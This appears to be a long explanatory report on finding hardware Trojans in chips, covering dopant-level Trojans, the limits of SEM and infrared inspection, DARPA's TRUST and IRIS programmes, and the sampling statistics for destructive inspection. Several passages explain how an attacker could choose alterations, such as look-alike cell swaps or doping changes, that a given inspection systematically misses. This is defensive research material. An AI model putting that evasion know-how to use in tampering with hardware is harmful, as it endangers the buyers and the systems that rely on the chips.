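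Dorschel and colleagues tried this on their 28 nm processor design, excluding 72 cells (nine problem types in eight variants each). The exclusions increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and worsened its timing by 0.047%. A design team has to examine a library only once, and doesn't need a microscope if the foundry provides each cell's via positions. The researchers also want library makers to adopt a rule that no two cell types may have the same via pattern.

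The defence only helps a buyer who can still change the design. A buyer with a lot of 1,000 finished chips cannot remove the look-alike cells, but can at least find out how many there are and where, and therefore which parts of the circuit the inspection cannot verify. A military buyer whose chips were designed years ago will often be in this position.

### Changes in the doping

Some Trojans do not require swapping a cell. Foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. One kind of dopant provides negative charge carriers and another positive ones, and a transistor needs the right kind in the right place. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that a foundry could disable or weaken chosen transistors by changing only their doping. This leaves the wiring, the transistor gates and the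 outlines of the active areas unchanged.

Their main example was a random number generator derived from one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It produces 128-bit numbers, which other parts of the system can use as secret keys. With the Trojan, each number had only as many unpredictable bits as the attacker wanted. If the attacker chose 32, a computer could easily try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities, compared with about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> without the Trojan. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness.

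Becker and colleagues considered microscopy a very reliable way to find extra wires and transistors. They argued that it would usually miss their Trojan, because changing the dopant does not change the shapes an inspector compares. They thought a dedicated setup might be able to identify dopants, but would be impractical for a design with millions of transistors.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) found in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an ordinary SEM could detect differences in doping. They used a test chip containing cells whose function depended only on their doping. They polished it down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the transistors, and in the SEM some contacts looked brighter than others.

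The difference in brightness comes from electric charge. At suitable settings, the beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it delivers, leaving it positively charged. Electrons from the silicon underneath flow in to replace the lost ones. The doping affects how easily they flow, because a boundary between differently doped regions blocks current in one direction. A contact with a good supply of electrons stays close to neutral and looks bright. If the supply is poor, positive charge builds up and pulls some of the escaping electrons back before they reach the detector, so the contact looks dark.

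The method depends on the microscope's magnification. At 100 or 400 times, Sugawara and colleagues could not distinguish the dopants. At 1,500 times, one of the four possible combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon stood out. They could tell all four apart only at about 6,000 times or higher. An image at 6,000 times covers a sixteenth of the area of one at 1,500, so an inspection can need sixteen times as many images. The team estimated that a small encryption circuit of 15,000 gates would need 77 images at the lower magnification, which implies more than 1,200 at the higher one.

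Some inspections can detect dopant Trojans, contrary to the claim that they are invisible, but most cannot. The blue team's method would miss them because it compares the patterns of vias and the shapes of cells. Changing the microscope's settings would not have been enough, because the brightness of a contact depends on the silicon beneath it, and preparing a chip from the back removes most or all of that silicon. A buyer worried about doping probably has to set aside separate chips and prepare them from the front.

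The 2014 result also may not apply to all chips or all alterations. The test chip came from a 180 nm process, so its contacts were much larger than those on the chips in the 2023 experiment. Sugawara's team distinguished kinds of dopant, but Becker's team had also described weakening a transistor by doping less of its area, which might not change the brightness of the contact.

### Chance misses and systematic misses

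A speck of dust or an invisible inversion can cause an inspector to pass an altered chip, but the two affect a buyer who inspects 50 chips very differently.

Dust causes misses by chance because it falls in a different place on each chip, as do most scratches and stitching errors. Suppose that a Trojan in the masks has altered the whole lot, and that dust or noise hides it on half the chips, independently. The chance that all 50 inspections miss it is (1/2)<sup>50</sup>, less than one in a quadrillion. The buyer can therefore tolerate a rather unreliable inspection if the sample contains many altered chips, but if it contains only one, there is only one chance to see the Trojan.

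An invisible inversion causes a systematic miss because the method cannot show the change on any chip. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin to choose between a Trojan that the inspection always reveals and one that it never reveals. The average detection rate is still one half. But the chance that all 50 inspections miss the Trojan is also one half, and destroying and inspecting the whole lot would not lower it.

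Real misses can fall between these cases. The 2023 experiment cannot show where its three misses fall, because the team inspected only one chip of each kind. Another 28 nm chip might have given a clearer image of the same cells. But the later analysis found the changes in the existing images, which suggests that the software was largely at fault, and the same software could well have failed again on the next chip.

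When a method systematically misses an alteration, the remedy is to use a different method. For a Trojan in the masks, inspecting 45 chips from the back and five from the front, at a magnification that shows the doping, is better than inspecting all 50 the same way. Keeping the images also lets the buyer apply better analysis methods published later without destroying more chips.

The blue team's 37 out of 40, or 92.5%, is the share of changes detected, so it can't be used as *d*, which is measured per chip. The software flagged at least seven real changes on every chip, so the team recognised all four altered chips, assuming that the reviewers could tell the real changes from the false alarms. But that result depends on there being ten changes to find on each chip. A Trojan that needs a trigger and dozens of added gates would give an inspector more chances than that, and the inspection would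 probably catch it. The Ibex Trojans needed only two or three swaps, so they would give an inspector far fewer chances.

The sample is also small. Inspection found three of six replaced cells at 28 nm, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Repeating the experiment on more chips would narrow that range, but the result would still apply only to randomly chosen cell swaps, not to changes in the wiring or doping, which the red team never made.

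An adversary who knows how the buyer inspects chips can choose a change that the inspection is likely to miss. If every replaced cell at 28 nm had an independent one-in-two chance of detection, a Trojan made of two swaps would escape a single inspection one time in four. But if both swaps come from the five pairs of cells with identical via patterns, and the inspector relies on those patterns, the Trojan escapes every time. For the same chip and microscope, the probability of detection, *d*, could be close to 1 for a block of added gates and zero for two well-chosen swaps.

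## DARPA's TRUST and IRIS programmes

In 2005, the Defense Science Board dismissed reverse engineering as a way to find altered chips. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then paid contractors to make it work. Its TRUST in Integrated Circuits programme awarded its first contracts in late 2007, and IRIS (Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits) followed in 2010. IRIS aimed to work out what a chip does without destroying it, though it is sometimes mistaken for a programme of destructive sampling. Contractors did the destructive work under TRUST, which allowed them to delayer only one chip.

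### What TRUST asked for

Dean Collins, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, assumed that the adversary was a nation state with a modern chip industry and plenty of time. *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008) describes the programme's three tasks. Two were to check the design of custom chips and to check custom chips from an untrusted foundry. The third concerned field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the buyer sets after manufacture by loading a file. Only the foundry task involved taking chips apart.

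Raytheon led the main industrial team. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*, the company's first contract was worth $11.9 million, and two more of $10.7 million each extended the work to early 2011. A separate group from the University of Southern California (USC), Stanford, Argonne National Laboratory and the microscope maker Xradia worked on X-ray analysis. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led a government red team, USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) supplied the test chips, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory decided how to score the results.

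*Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008), from the Johns Hopkins team, gives the targets for the first one-year phase, which was scored by counting transistors. For a chip of 100,000 transistors from an untrusted foundry, a contractor had to find 90% of the altered transistors while wrongly flagging no more than one in 1,000 of the others. The contractor had 480 hours, counting both human and machine time. The FPGA targets were the same, and for custom chip design the detection target was 80%. In each later phase the chips were to get larger, the time shorter and both error limits stricter.

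*DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort* (Collins, 2007) shows why the unit of counting matters, using a chip of a million transistors, two of them rogue. One test flags five transistors, one of which is rogue, so it finds half the alteration and raises four false alarms. Another test flags a whole adder of 2,048 transistors as faulty. The adder contains both rogue transistors, so the test scores 100% for detection, but it also flags 2,046 good transistors, about 0.2% of the chip and twice the false-alarm limit for TRUST's first phase.

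Wilt and colleagues also worked out how much evidence a contractor would need. Showing with 90% confidence that a method finds 90% of altered transistors requires a test chip with at least 21 of them. If the chip has only 21, the method must find them all; if it has 1,000, the method must find at least 913. A contractor could wrongly flag up to 87 transistors out of 100,000 and still show, with the same confidence, that the false-alarm rate was below one in 1,000.

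Puschner and colleagues' inspection of a 28 nm chip would have been well within the false-alarm limit but would have missed the detection target. It raised 360 false alarms among 1.47 million cells, or 0.025%, and found only seven of the ten changes. The comparison is rough because the experiment counted cells and examined a single layer. The inspection was much faster, taking about 40 hours of imaging and computing for a far larger circuit, but that figure excludes preparing the chip and reviewing the alarms.

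### From altered transistors to altered chips

A buyer who wants to accept or reject a lot needs *d*, which TRUST's targets do not supply directly. Suppose a Trojan changes *k* transistors and the inspection flags each of them with probability 0.9, independently. The chance that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.1<sup>*k*</sup>

which is 99% for a Trojan of only two transistors. But a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 also allows about 100 false alarms on every chip of this size, altered or not. A buyer who rejected any chip with an alarm would reject practically all of them. So *d* depends mostly on how well someone can sort the real alarm from the other hundred, and the targets do not cover that step.

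It is also doubtful that altered transistors are detected independently, since a look-alike cell hides all its altered transistors at once. The Johns Hopkins team recognised a related problem. If a laboratory combines techniques that tend to miss the same alterations, multiplying their miss rates understates the combined miss rate.

For a buyer with 1,000 chips, the bigger gap is between the one chip taken apart and the rest. Collins described the foundry task as a mixture of destructive and non-destructive reverse engineering. The difficulties Collins listed included a limit of one delayered device, circuits of nine or more layers, and features of 90 nm or smaller. Finding a Trojan present in only a few chips would therefore depend on X-rays and other methods that leave the chip intact. In 2007 Collins had named "Determining if all the chips on a single wafer are identical" as a key technical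 challenge.

Wilt and colleagues also concluded that the buyer needs fresh measurements for every design, even if the foundry's earlier work was clean. An adversary may leave one design alone because the risk of exposure is too high, then alter the next. They did not discuss a second lot of the same design, but the argument applies just as well to it.

### What came of TRUST

The targets were go/no-go milestones, so Raytheon's contracts for the second and third phases suggest that DARPA was satisfied with its progress, but they do not show what detection rate Raytheon reached. DARPA's summary of the programme, *TRUST*, explains the scoring and the three phases, but neither it nor the agency's summary of IRIS gives any results. A buyer therefore cannot take a value of *d* from either summary or use them to judge whether the Defense Science Board's pessimism was justified.

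TRUST set a useful precedent by asking for a false-alarm rate alongside every detection rate. It also counted any change to the chip as something to find, whether or not it looked like a Trojan, except for harmless changes such as the extra metal that foundries add so they can polish each layer flat.

### IRIS: working out what a chip does

TRUST's foundry task started from a trusted layout file, whereas IRIS was for buyers who might have only a partial specification, as is common with commercial parts. DARPA's *IRIS* describes the aim as deriving the function of digital, analogue and mixed chips without destroying them. Contractors would need to image the chip, recognise its transistors and then work out how they connect. DARPA classed that last step as NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large case.

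The other arm of the programme dealt with reliability. It aimed to judge how long a type of chip would last by testing a limited number of samples. The word "samples" may be the source of the confusion about IRIS, but these were samples for ageing tests, and the programme did not propose to delayer them in search of Trojans. DARPA's *IRIS Test Article Generation* (2011), a contracting notice, keeps the two apart: it asks for "nondestructive" techniques for identifying function and detecting changes, and separately for ways to determine lifespan from a "significantly reduced number of samples". (Andrew Huang's later infrared method for looking inside chips is also called IRIS but has no connection with the programme.)

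DARPA published its call for proposals for IRIS in September 2010. Its February 2011 budget request listed $10.0 million for the programme in 2010, $22.9 million in 2011 and a proposed $30.0 million for 2012. The tools were to work on chips made in a 32 nm process, then the leading edge. DARPA planned to derive the function of 45 nm digital and mixed-signal circuits and demonstrate reliability estimates from smaller samples by the end of 2012.

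These goals are much vaguer than TRUST's. The budget entry gives no detection rate, false-alarm limit or sample size. The planned 45 nm demonstration was also to use unaltered circuits, so success would have shown that contractors could recover a circuit, but not that they could find a Trojan in it.

Luna Innovations, which had worked on FPGAs under TRUST, received $12.0 million, according to DARPA's *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS)* (2011). DARPA also awarded Case Western Reserve University $2.3 million. DARPA's *Integrity and Reliability of Integrate CircuitS (IRIS)* (2016) announced a third-phase IRIS contract with USC for about $691,000. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

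### Test chips with known answers

A detection rate means little unless somebody knows what there was to detect, and ISI had that role in both programmes. It received $14.9 million over two phases for IRIS. According to a DARPA notice, its test articles could be finished custom chips or design files for custom chips or FPGAs, and ISI was to give them to the other contractors at the government's direction. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) reported that the project leaders, Jeff Draper and Matt French, expected to deliver about ten designs in three years, covering both integrity and reliability.

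ISI had an unusual advantage in MOSIS, its own service for getting research chips manufactured at low cost, so it could put alterations into real silicon, which Puschner and colleagues could not. Draper and French (2015) stressed in *IRIS (Integrity and Reliability in Integrated Circuits) Test Article Generation (ITAG)* that ISI could build the articles on state-of-the-art processes at a reasonable cost. Ten designs could have covered several kinds of alteration and ageing, but hardly enough of each to measure a small miss rate.

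### The microscope at Crane and the shared laboratory

The clearest public product of IRIS is the Advanced Scanning Optical Microscope. DARPA (2014) announced that the research institute SRI International had supplied it to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana. The microscope scans a chip with a very narrow infrared laser beam and gives information about the chip's construction and how its circuits work, down to individual transistors. The Navy planned to use it on suspect parts, including chips that law enforcement had confiscated.

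DARPA wrote that the beam probes circuits "at nanometer levels", but this does not mean it can photograph the outlines of small cells. The infrared light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of more than 1,000 nm, which is too long for that. A laboratory can still learn a good deal from how a working circuit responds to the laser. The announcement gives no detection rate for Trojans and is mainly about counterfeits. Many of these are old or relabelled parts, which an examiner can often recognise without finding a change of a few transistors.

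Later that year, Crane and the Air Force Research Laboratory began sharing files, design software and test results through what DARPA called a virtual lab. *DARPA Virtual Lab Advances DoD’s Ability to Test Critical Microelectronics* (2014), in the US Navy magazine CHIPS, describes one of the lab's investigations. The two laboratories and ISI traced the erratic behaviour of some chips to a design fault and corrected it by altering the circuit with a 1,340 nm laser. The usual repair, with a focused ion beam, risks destroying the chip.

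The diagnosis was impressive, but the team was investigating chips that already misbehaved, and a dormant Trojan gives no such clue. The repair also suggests that a well-equipped attacker might be able to change the circuit of a single finished chip and leave it working. That chip would then differ from every other chip in its lot.

### Later programmes and Pentagon rules

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, worked on related problems. IARPA's *TIC Proposers Day* (2011) introduced Trusted Integrated Chips, a programme on secure fabrication at a time when large foundries dominated the production of advanced chips. IARPA later ran RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics), which sought faster ways to image all the layers of an advanced chip for inspection.

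Pentagon policy has relied more on vetting suppliers than on inspecting chips. Instruction 5200.44, issued in November 2012, told weapons programmes how to protect their most critical functions. *DoD Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) describes the instruction as combining engineering, supply-chain management, intelligence, and software and hardware assurance. At a 2016 National Academies workshop, a Pentagon official said that the instruction required custom chips to come from accredited suppliers at every stage from design to packaging. Another participant pointed out that the policies did not cover commercial off-the-shelf parts. Buyers of those parts therefore got the least help from accreditation, and they also seldom have a layout file to check the chips against.

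In its 2018 budget, the Department of Defense planned to improve its ability to evaluate chips while gaining wider access to advanced commercial factories. Wider access makes inspection more important, because accreditation provides no assurance about unaccredited factories.

### Why ageing needs fewer samples

Researchers working on the reliability part of IRIS had a realistic chance of learning about a whole production run from a few chips, because chips wear out in known ways. DARPA named four of these. In negative bias temperature instability and hot carrier injection, charge becomes trapped in or near a transistor's insulating layer, and the transistor gradually switches more slowly. In time-dependent dielectric breakdown, defects build up in that layer until it conducts. In electromigration, current slowly pushes metal atoms along the wiring until a gap opens.

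Engineers can describe these processes with equations that have only a few unknown constants. The usual one for electromigration is Black's equation:

*t* = *A* × *J*<sup>−*m*</sup> × e<sup>*E*/(*kT*)</sup>

Here *t* is the median time to failure, *J* the current density in the wire, *T* the absolute temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant (above, *k* was the number of altered transistors). The constants *A*, *m* and *E* depend on the materials and the process. A laboratory runs some chips hot and at high current until they fail, fits the constants and calculates the lifetime under normal conditions. If *E* is 0.9 electronvolts, a plausible value for copper wiring, wires at 125 °C fail about 270 times faster than wires at 55 °C carrying the same current, so six weeks in an oven at 125 °C is equivalent to about 30 years of service at 55 °C.

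This works because chips of the same design and process share the same constants. Their failure times vary, but a moderate sample shows the spread as well as the average. It reveals much less about rare manufacturing defects, which may affect one chip in thousands, and it can mislead if a supplier has mixed used chips into the lot. A saboteur could also shorten the life of selected chips by thinning a wire in each, and testing unaltered chips from the same lot would not reveal this.

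Wear follows physical laws that all the chips share, so if 50 chips out of 1,000 have wiring that should last 30 years, there is good reason to expect about the same from the other 950. Physics gives no similar reason to expect the 950 to be free of Trojans when the 50 are, because an attacker could have altered other chips and left those 50 unchanged.

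## What a clean sample shows when faults are random

Makers of airbags and missiles have the same problem as the chip buyer, because fully testing a unit uses it up. Their sampling statistics come from quality control, which treats faults as accidents. The mathematics is the same for a defective chip and an altered one, so *K* can count either. First assume that *d* is 1, meaning that an inspector who examines a faulty chip always notices the fault.

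### The chance of catching at least one

The buyer picks *n* chips at random, which makes every possible set of *n* chips equally likely. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, and C(*N* − *K*, *n*) of them contain only sound chips. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the *K* faulty chips is therefore

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

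The hypergeometric formula gives the probability that a sample contains no faulty chips, and drawing the chips one at a time gives the same answer. If 50 of the 1,000 chips are faulty and 50 are sampled, the first chip drawn is sound with probability 950/1,000. If it is, the second is sound with probability 949/999, and so on down to 901/951 for the fiftieth. Multiplying the 50 fractions gives a probability of 0.072 that every sampled chip is sound, so the sample contains at least one faulty chip 92.8% of the time.

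In a very large lot, taking out a few chips barely changes the mix, and every draw has practically the same chance *p* = *K*/*N* of hitting a faulty one. The formula then simplifies to the binomial form:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Faulty chips in a lot of 1,000 | Chance that 50 chips include one | Same fault rate, very large lot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 40.3% | 39.5% |
| 20 (2%) | 64.5% | 63.6% |
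| 50 (5%) | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| 100 (10%) | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The binomial formula slightly understates the chance of finding a faulty chip, so a buyer who uses it for a smaller lot gets a cautious estimate.

Both formulas hold if the buyer picks the sample at random, even if the faults are not random. Whether the faults are accidental matters when the buyer decides which values of *K* to worry about.

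### Why the lot size hardly matters

Suppose the buyer wants a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty chip if 5% of the lot is faulty. In a very large lot, the chance that a sample of *n* chips contains no faulty ones is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which must be no more than 0.05. So *n* must be at least 58.4, and the buyer must destroy 59 chips. *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* gives the exact numbers for smaller lots, which Wendelberger calculated for checking nuclear material at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

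| Lot size | Sample needed | Share of the lot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 95% |
| 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 200 | 51 | 26% |
| 500 | 56 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | 59 | 0.6% |
| 10,000,000 | 59 | 0.0006% |

The required sample grows by only two chips when the lot grows from 1,000 to 10 million, because each chip the buyer draws has about a one-in-twenty chance of being faulty in either case. Lot size matters only when the sample uses up a good part of the lot. This puts military buyers with small production runs at a disadvantage, since they must destroy 45 chips from a lot of 100 to get the same assurance.

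All this holds for a fixed fault *rate*. A rate of 5% means 50 faulty chips in a lot of 1,000 and 500,000 in a lot of 10 million, so a sample sized for that rate does not help against an attacker who alters only one or a few chips. Lower rates need larger samples. For a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty chip when 1% are faulty, the buyer has to destroy 299 chips from a very large lot or 258 from a lot of 1,000.

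People also get the arithmetic wrong for small lots. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, had two methods for sizing its test samples. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, showed that one of them gave samples that were too small. For a 90% chance of catching a 10% defect rate among 20 weapons, it gave 11 tests instead of the correct 14, because it in effect assumed an extra defective weapon. Wendelberger warns against using a fractional number of defects. Three per cent of 78 items is 2.34 defects, and mathematical software accepts this impossible number and returns a sample size of 56. Treating the lot as a mix of cases with two and three defects gives the correct answer, 58.

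If a sample of *n* chips shows no faults, buyers can work out without software that the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05, where *p* is the fault rate, and taking logarithms, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For 50 chips the rule gives 6%, and the exact binomial limit is 5.8%.

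### What the certificate says

If 57 or more chips in a lot of 1,000 had been faulty, the hypergeometric formula shows that a random sample of 50 would have included at least one of them more than 95% of the time. A buyer who finds none in the sample can therefore state with 95% confidence that the lot contained no more than 56 faulty chips.

All of those faulty chips would be among the 950 that go into service, where they would make up 5.9%. Darby credits this point to a colleague, Douglas Loescher. In Darby's example, testing 37 of 100 units and finding no defects gives 90% confidence that at least 95% of the original population was sound. But if five units were defective, all five would be among the 63 left, so the same result gives 90% confidence only that at least about 92% of those 63 are sound.

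The 95% describes how often the test would catch a lot over the limit. It doesn't measure how common such lots are, so it isn't the probability that this particular lot is within the limit. If a factory put 60 faulty chips in every lot of 1,000, about one lot in 24 would pass the test, and each lot that passed would still contain 60 faulty chips.

Being certain of zero defects requires testing every unit, as *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items*, a 2012 paper from Sandia, points out. A sample therefore cannot meet one aim of testing nuclear weapons that Mueller gave in *Surveillance of the future stockpile*, to "assure that when we do not find problems, none exist". In the Sandia paper's example, a clean sample of 25 from 500 gives 93% confidence that no more than 10% are defective, but only 23% confidence that no more than 1% are.

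The Sandia paper also quantifies the advantage that ageing tests have over a search for Trojans. When typical units are a long way from failing, measuring as few as five can show with 90% confidence that less than 2% fall short. A search for Trojans can only be a pass-or-fail test, and testing 50 units from 500 that way supports a similar claim with only about 60% confidence.

### When the inspector can miss a fault

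The Sandia paper calls it the foremost assumption behind these formulas that the test detects every defect in the sample. Chip inspection does not meet that standard. If misses happen by chance and independently on each chip, the correction is simple. A sampled chip raises the alarm only if it is faulty, with probability *p*, and the inspector recognises the fault, with probability *d*. The chance of catching at least one becomes

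1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

and the rule of three becomes 3/(*nd*). If *d* is one half, 50 clean chips give an upper limit of about 12% instead of 6%. For a 95% chance of catching a 5% fault rate in a large lot, the buyer needs 66 chips if *d* is 0.9, 119 if it is 0.5 and 598 if it is 0.1. A mediocre inspection is therefore usable if the buyer can spare the chips.

Systematic misses, such as a swap between two look-alike cells, put a cap on the result instead. Let *v* be the probability that the alteration is of a kind the method can see at all. Then the chance of catching it is

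*v* × [1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

where *d* now covers only the visible kinds. However many chips the buyer destroys, this can never exceed *v*.

Suppose 5% of a large lot is altered, the inspection detects half of all alterations on average, and the buyer destroys 200 chips. The probability of finding at least one altered chip is 99.4% if every miss is due to chance, but only 50% if every miss is systematic.

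### How likely is it that the rest are clean?

Most buyers want to know the probability that all the remaining chips are sound. Unlike confidence limits, Bayes' rule gives this probability, but the buyer has to assign a probability to each value of *K* beforehand. These starting probabilities are called the prior.

One way to express complete ignorance is to treat every *K* from 0 to *N* as equally likely. The probability of each *K* after a clean sample is then proportional to the chance that a lot with *K* faulty chips would produce one, C(*N* − *K*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*). For *K* = 0 that chance is 1. Added up over all values of *K*, the chances come to (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives the probability that every remaining chip is sound:

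(*n* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

In the running example this is 51/1,001, or about 5%. To be 95% sure under this prior, the buyer would have to destroy 950 chips to certify the last 50.

Under the same assumptions, the chance that a given remaining chip is sound is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) = 51/52, or 98%. With 950 chips and about a 2% chance of a fault in each, the buyer should still expect around 18 faulty ones. The 98% may be good enough if a fault in one chip does limited harm, but for a system that a single altered chip could disable, the relevant figure is the 5% chance that all 950 are sound.

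Treating every *K* as equally likely is less neutral than it sounds. It gives an entirely clean lot a prior probability of one in 1,001 and expects half the chips to be faulty, which no buyer of ordinary chips believes. If the buyer instead gives substantial weight to a clean lot, the answer changes completely:

| Belief before inspection | Chance of a clean lot before | Chance after 50 clean chips |
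|---|---|---|
| Every *K* from 0 to 1,000 equally likely | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Half: clean lot. Half: every *K* from 1 to 1,000 equally likely | 50% | 98.2% |
| Half: clean lot. Half: exactly 50 faulty | 50% | 93.3% |
| Half: clean lot. Half: exactly one faulty | 50% | 51.3% |

The inspection result is the same in every row. The second row reaches 98% partly because the buyer started at 50%, and partly because under that prior a bad lot usually has hundreds of faulty chips, which a sample would be very unlikely to miss. That is a reasonable assumption about a factory process that has gone wrong. The last row also starts at 50%, but a clean sample barely changes that figure.

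A buyer who quotes a probability that the remaining chips are clean should therefore also state the prior. The confidence limit needs no prior, which is probably why engineering standards prefer it, but it is less useful because it doesn't give the probability that the remaining chips are clean.

### Zero-acceptance plans for chips

A zero-acceptance plan rejects the whole lot if the sample contains one defective chip. *LTPD*, a reference page on sampling, gives the minimum sample sizes from older American military specifications. For a zero-acceptance plan at 90% confidence, excluding a 10% defect rate requires 22 chips, a 5% rate requires 45 and a 3% rate requires 76. These are the binomial results, rounded up.

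The same page wrongly says that when a lot fails, this shows with 90% confidence that its defect rate is above the limit. With a sample of 45, a lot with 1% defective chips fails more than a third of the time. Zero-acceptance plans often reject lots with few defects, and false alarms make this worse. If inspectors wrongly condemn 1% of sound chips, a perfect lot has about a 40% chance of failing when they examine 50.

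The American military standard for destructive analysis, MIL-STD-1580, dates from 1980 and covers electronic parts from capacitors to chips. *Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA) of Electronic Components* (Lilani, Devaney and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum sample as 2% of the lot or five units, whichever is greater, capped at 30. The recommended sample is double that for parts from makers without military qualification. Projects can approve smaller samples for expensive or scarce parts, and in practice the most common sample is one to five units. The table shows the lowest fault rate that a clean sample of each size excludes with 95% confidence, using the large-lot formula.

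| Chips destroyed | Where the number comes from | Fault rate excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low end of common practice | 95% |
| 5 | Minimum, for lots of up to 250 | 45% |
| 20 | Lot of 1,000 | 14% |
| 30 | Maximum, reached at a lot of 1,500 | 9.5% |
| 40 | Lot of 1,000, doubled for an unqualified maker | 7.2% |
| 50 | The running example | 5.8% |

A clean sample of five is weak evidence against any fault that isn't very common. Laboratories pull on bond wires, test seals for leaks, and look for cracks, contamination and badly formed metal. Many of these faults are common in a batch when they occur, because a misadjusted machine tends to spoil much of what it processes, so a handful of units may be enough to reveal them.

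The analysis uses an SEM, at magnifications of up to several thousand, to check workmanship. No step compares every cell with the layout file, so the analysis's *d* for a small Trojan must be close to zero. Even a sample of 30 would provide almost no evidence about whether the chips contain one.

NASA's *S-311-M-70, Destructive Physical Analysis*, which sets the rules for Goddard Space Flight Center, allows smaller samples than the military standard because the centre buys in small lots. This makes sense financially but has little statistical justification, because the number of chips needed to exclude a given fault rate falls slowly as lots shrink.

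Other plans increase the sample for large lots, although this is barely necessary statistically. *MIL-PRF-49462C*, a military specification for resistors, calls for 13 parts from a lot of 125, 34 from a lot of 1,000 and 102 from lots above 500,000. The biggest lots get the most protection, presumably because a mistake there affects the most equipment. If a sample fails, the supplier may screen the lot, remove the defects and submit it once more. A buyer looking for Trojans by delayering cannot do this, because the only screening test would destroy the lot.

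Counterfeit parts have their own standard, SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016), which applies when a buyer has decided to use parts from a broker or of unknown history. PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for people who accredit test laboratories, describes a zero-acceptance plan with separate rules for lots of more than 200 parts and for smaller lots. Testing stops if a single part is suspect, and the customer can then have the laboratory resume, take a larger sample or test every part.

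The standard also deals with imperfect inspection more openly than most. It rates each set of tests by its average confidence of detecting the relevant defects, with a target of 65% for moderate-risk parts (Azarian 2022, *SAE AS6171*). Using 0.65 as a rough value of *d* would raise the fault rate that a clean sample excludes by about half. An average can hide a type of defect that the tests never detect, so laboratories must also list the defects they know their tests do not cover.

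Most counterfeits are recycled, relabelled or copied parts, often with visible signs such as traces of old markings. Azarian, who chaired the AS6171 committee, noted that the release then in force did not address deliberately tampered parts, though the committee was developing methods for them. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) also excludes tampered devices from its ratings. Passing AS6171 under those rules was therefore no evidence that a lot was free of Trojans.

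### Sampling the nuclear stockpile

The United States applies the same arithmetic to its nuclear weapons. According to Sandia Lab News' *Stockpile surveillance program overview*, from the early 2000s, staff drew 11 weapons at random each year from each of nine types. Testing 22 weapons of each type over two years gave the programme a 90% chance of finding a defect that affected one weapon in ten (1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup> = 90.2%). *A Random Onset Model for Degradation of High-Reliability Systems*, by Vander Wiel, Wilson and colleagues, calls this a 90/10/2 plan. *Weapons surveillance* (Coggeshall, 2021) quotes a Los Alamos engineer giving the same standard. *The Transition of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Towards Nuclear-Zero* (Fernandez, 2011) gives the period as three years and argues that the approach breaks down as the stockpile shrinks.

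Sampling can easily miss rarer defects. Two years of sampling would miss a defect present in 5% of the weapons about one time in three, and a defect present in 1% about four times in five.

Only some of the testing is destructive. Coggeshall describes staff taking weapons apart and examining the pieces without damaging them, then choosing a few for tests that leave the components unusable. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2006), staff destructively disassembled the nuclear components of just one weapon of each type each year. At that rate, it would take 22 years to reach the 90% standard for a defect that only this work could reveal.

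Results that old would also have lost some of their value. Vander Wiel and colleagues modelled a stockpile whose reliability could begin to decline in any year. When they stopped testing in the model after 15 years of clean tests on 11 weapons a year, the best estimate of reliability did not change, but its lower limits began to fall by about one percentage point a year.

The programme looks for faults with ordinary causes. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Stockpile Surveillance Program* (2009) lists handling and ageing among these causes. A separate effort called Nuclear Enterprise Assurance handles deliberate interference. According to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), its job is to prevent, detect and limit subversion of the weapons and of the facilities that design, produce and test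 them. A plan designed to find a defect in one weapon in ten is suited to finding a bad batch of batteries, but a saboteur would have no reason to alter that many weapons.

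## What changes when an adversary chooses which chips to alter

Accidental faults occur independently of how the buyer samples, but a saboteur can learn the sampling plan and choose an attack that the plan will probably miss. For this reason, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish quality control, which deals with random faults, from inspection games, in which an opponent acts strategically.

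The hypergeometric formula holds for sabotage as it does for accidents, because the buyer still draws the sample at random. It holds only if the attacker cannot predict or influence the draw.

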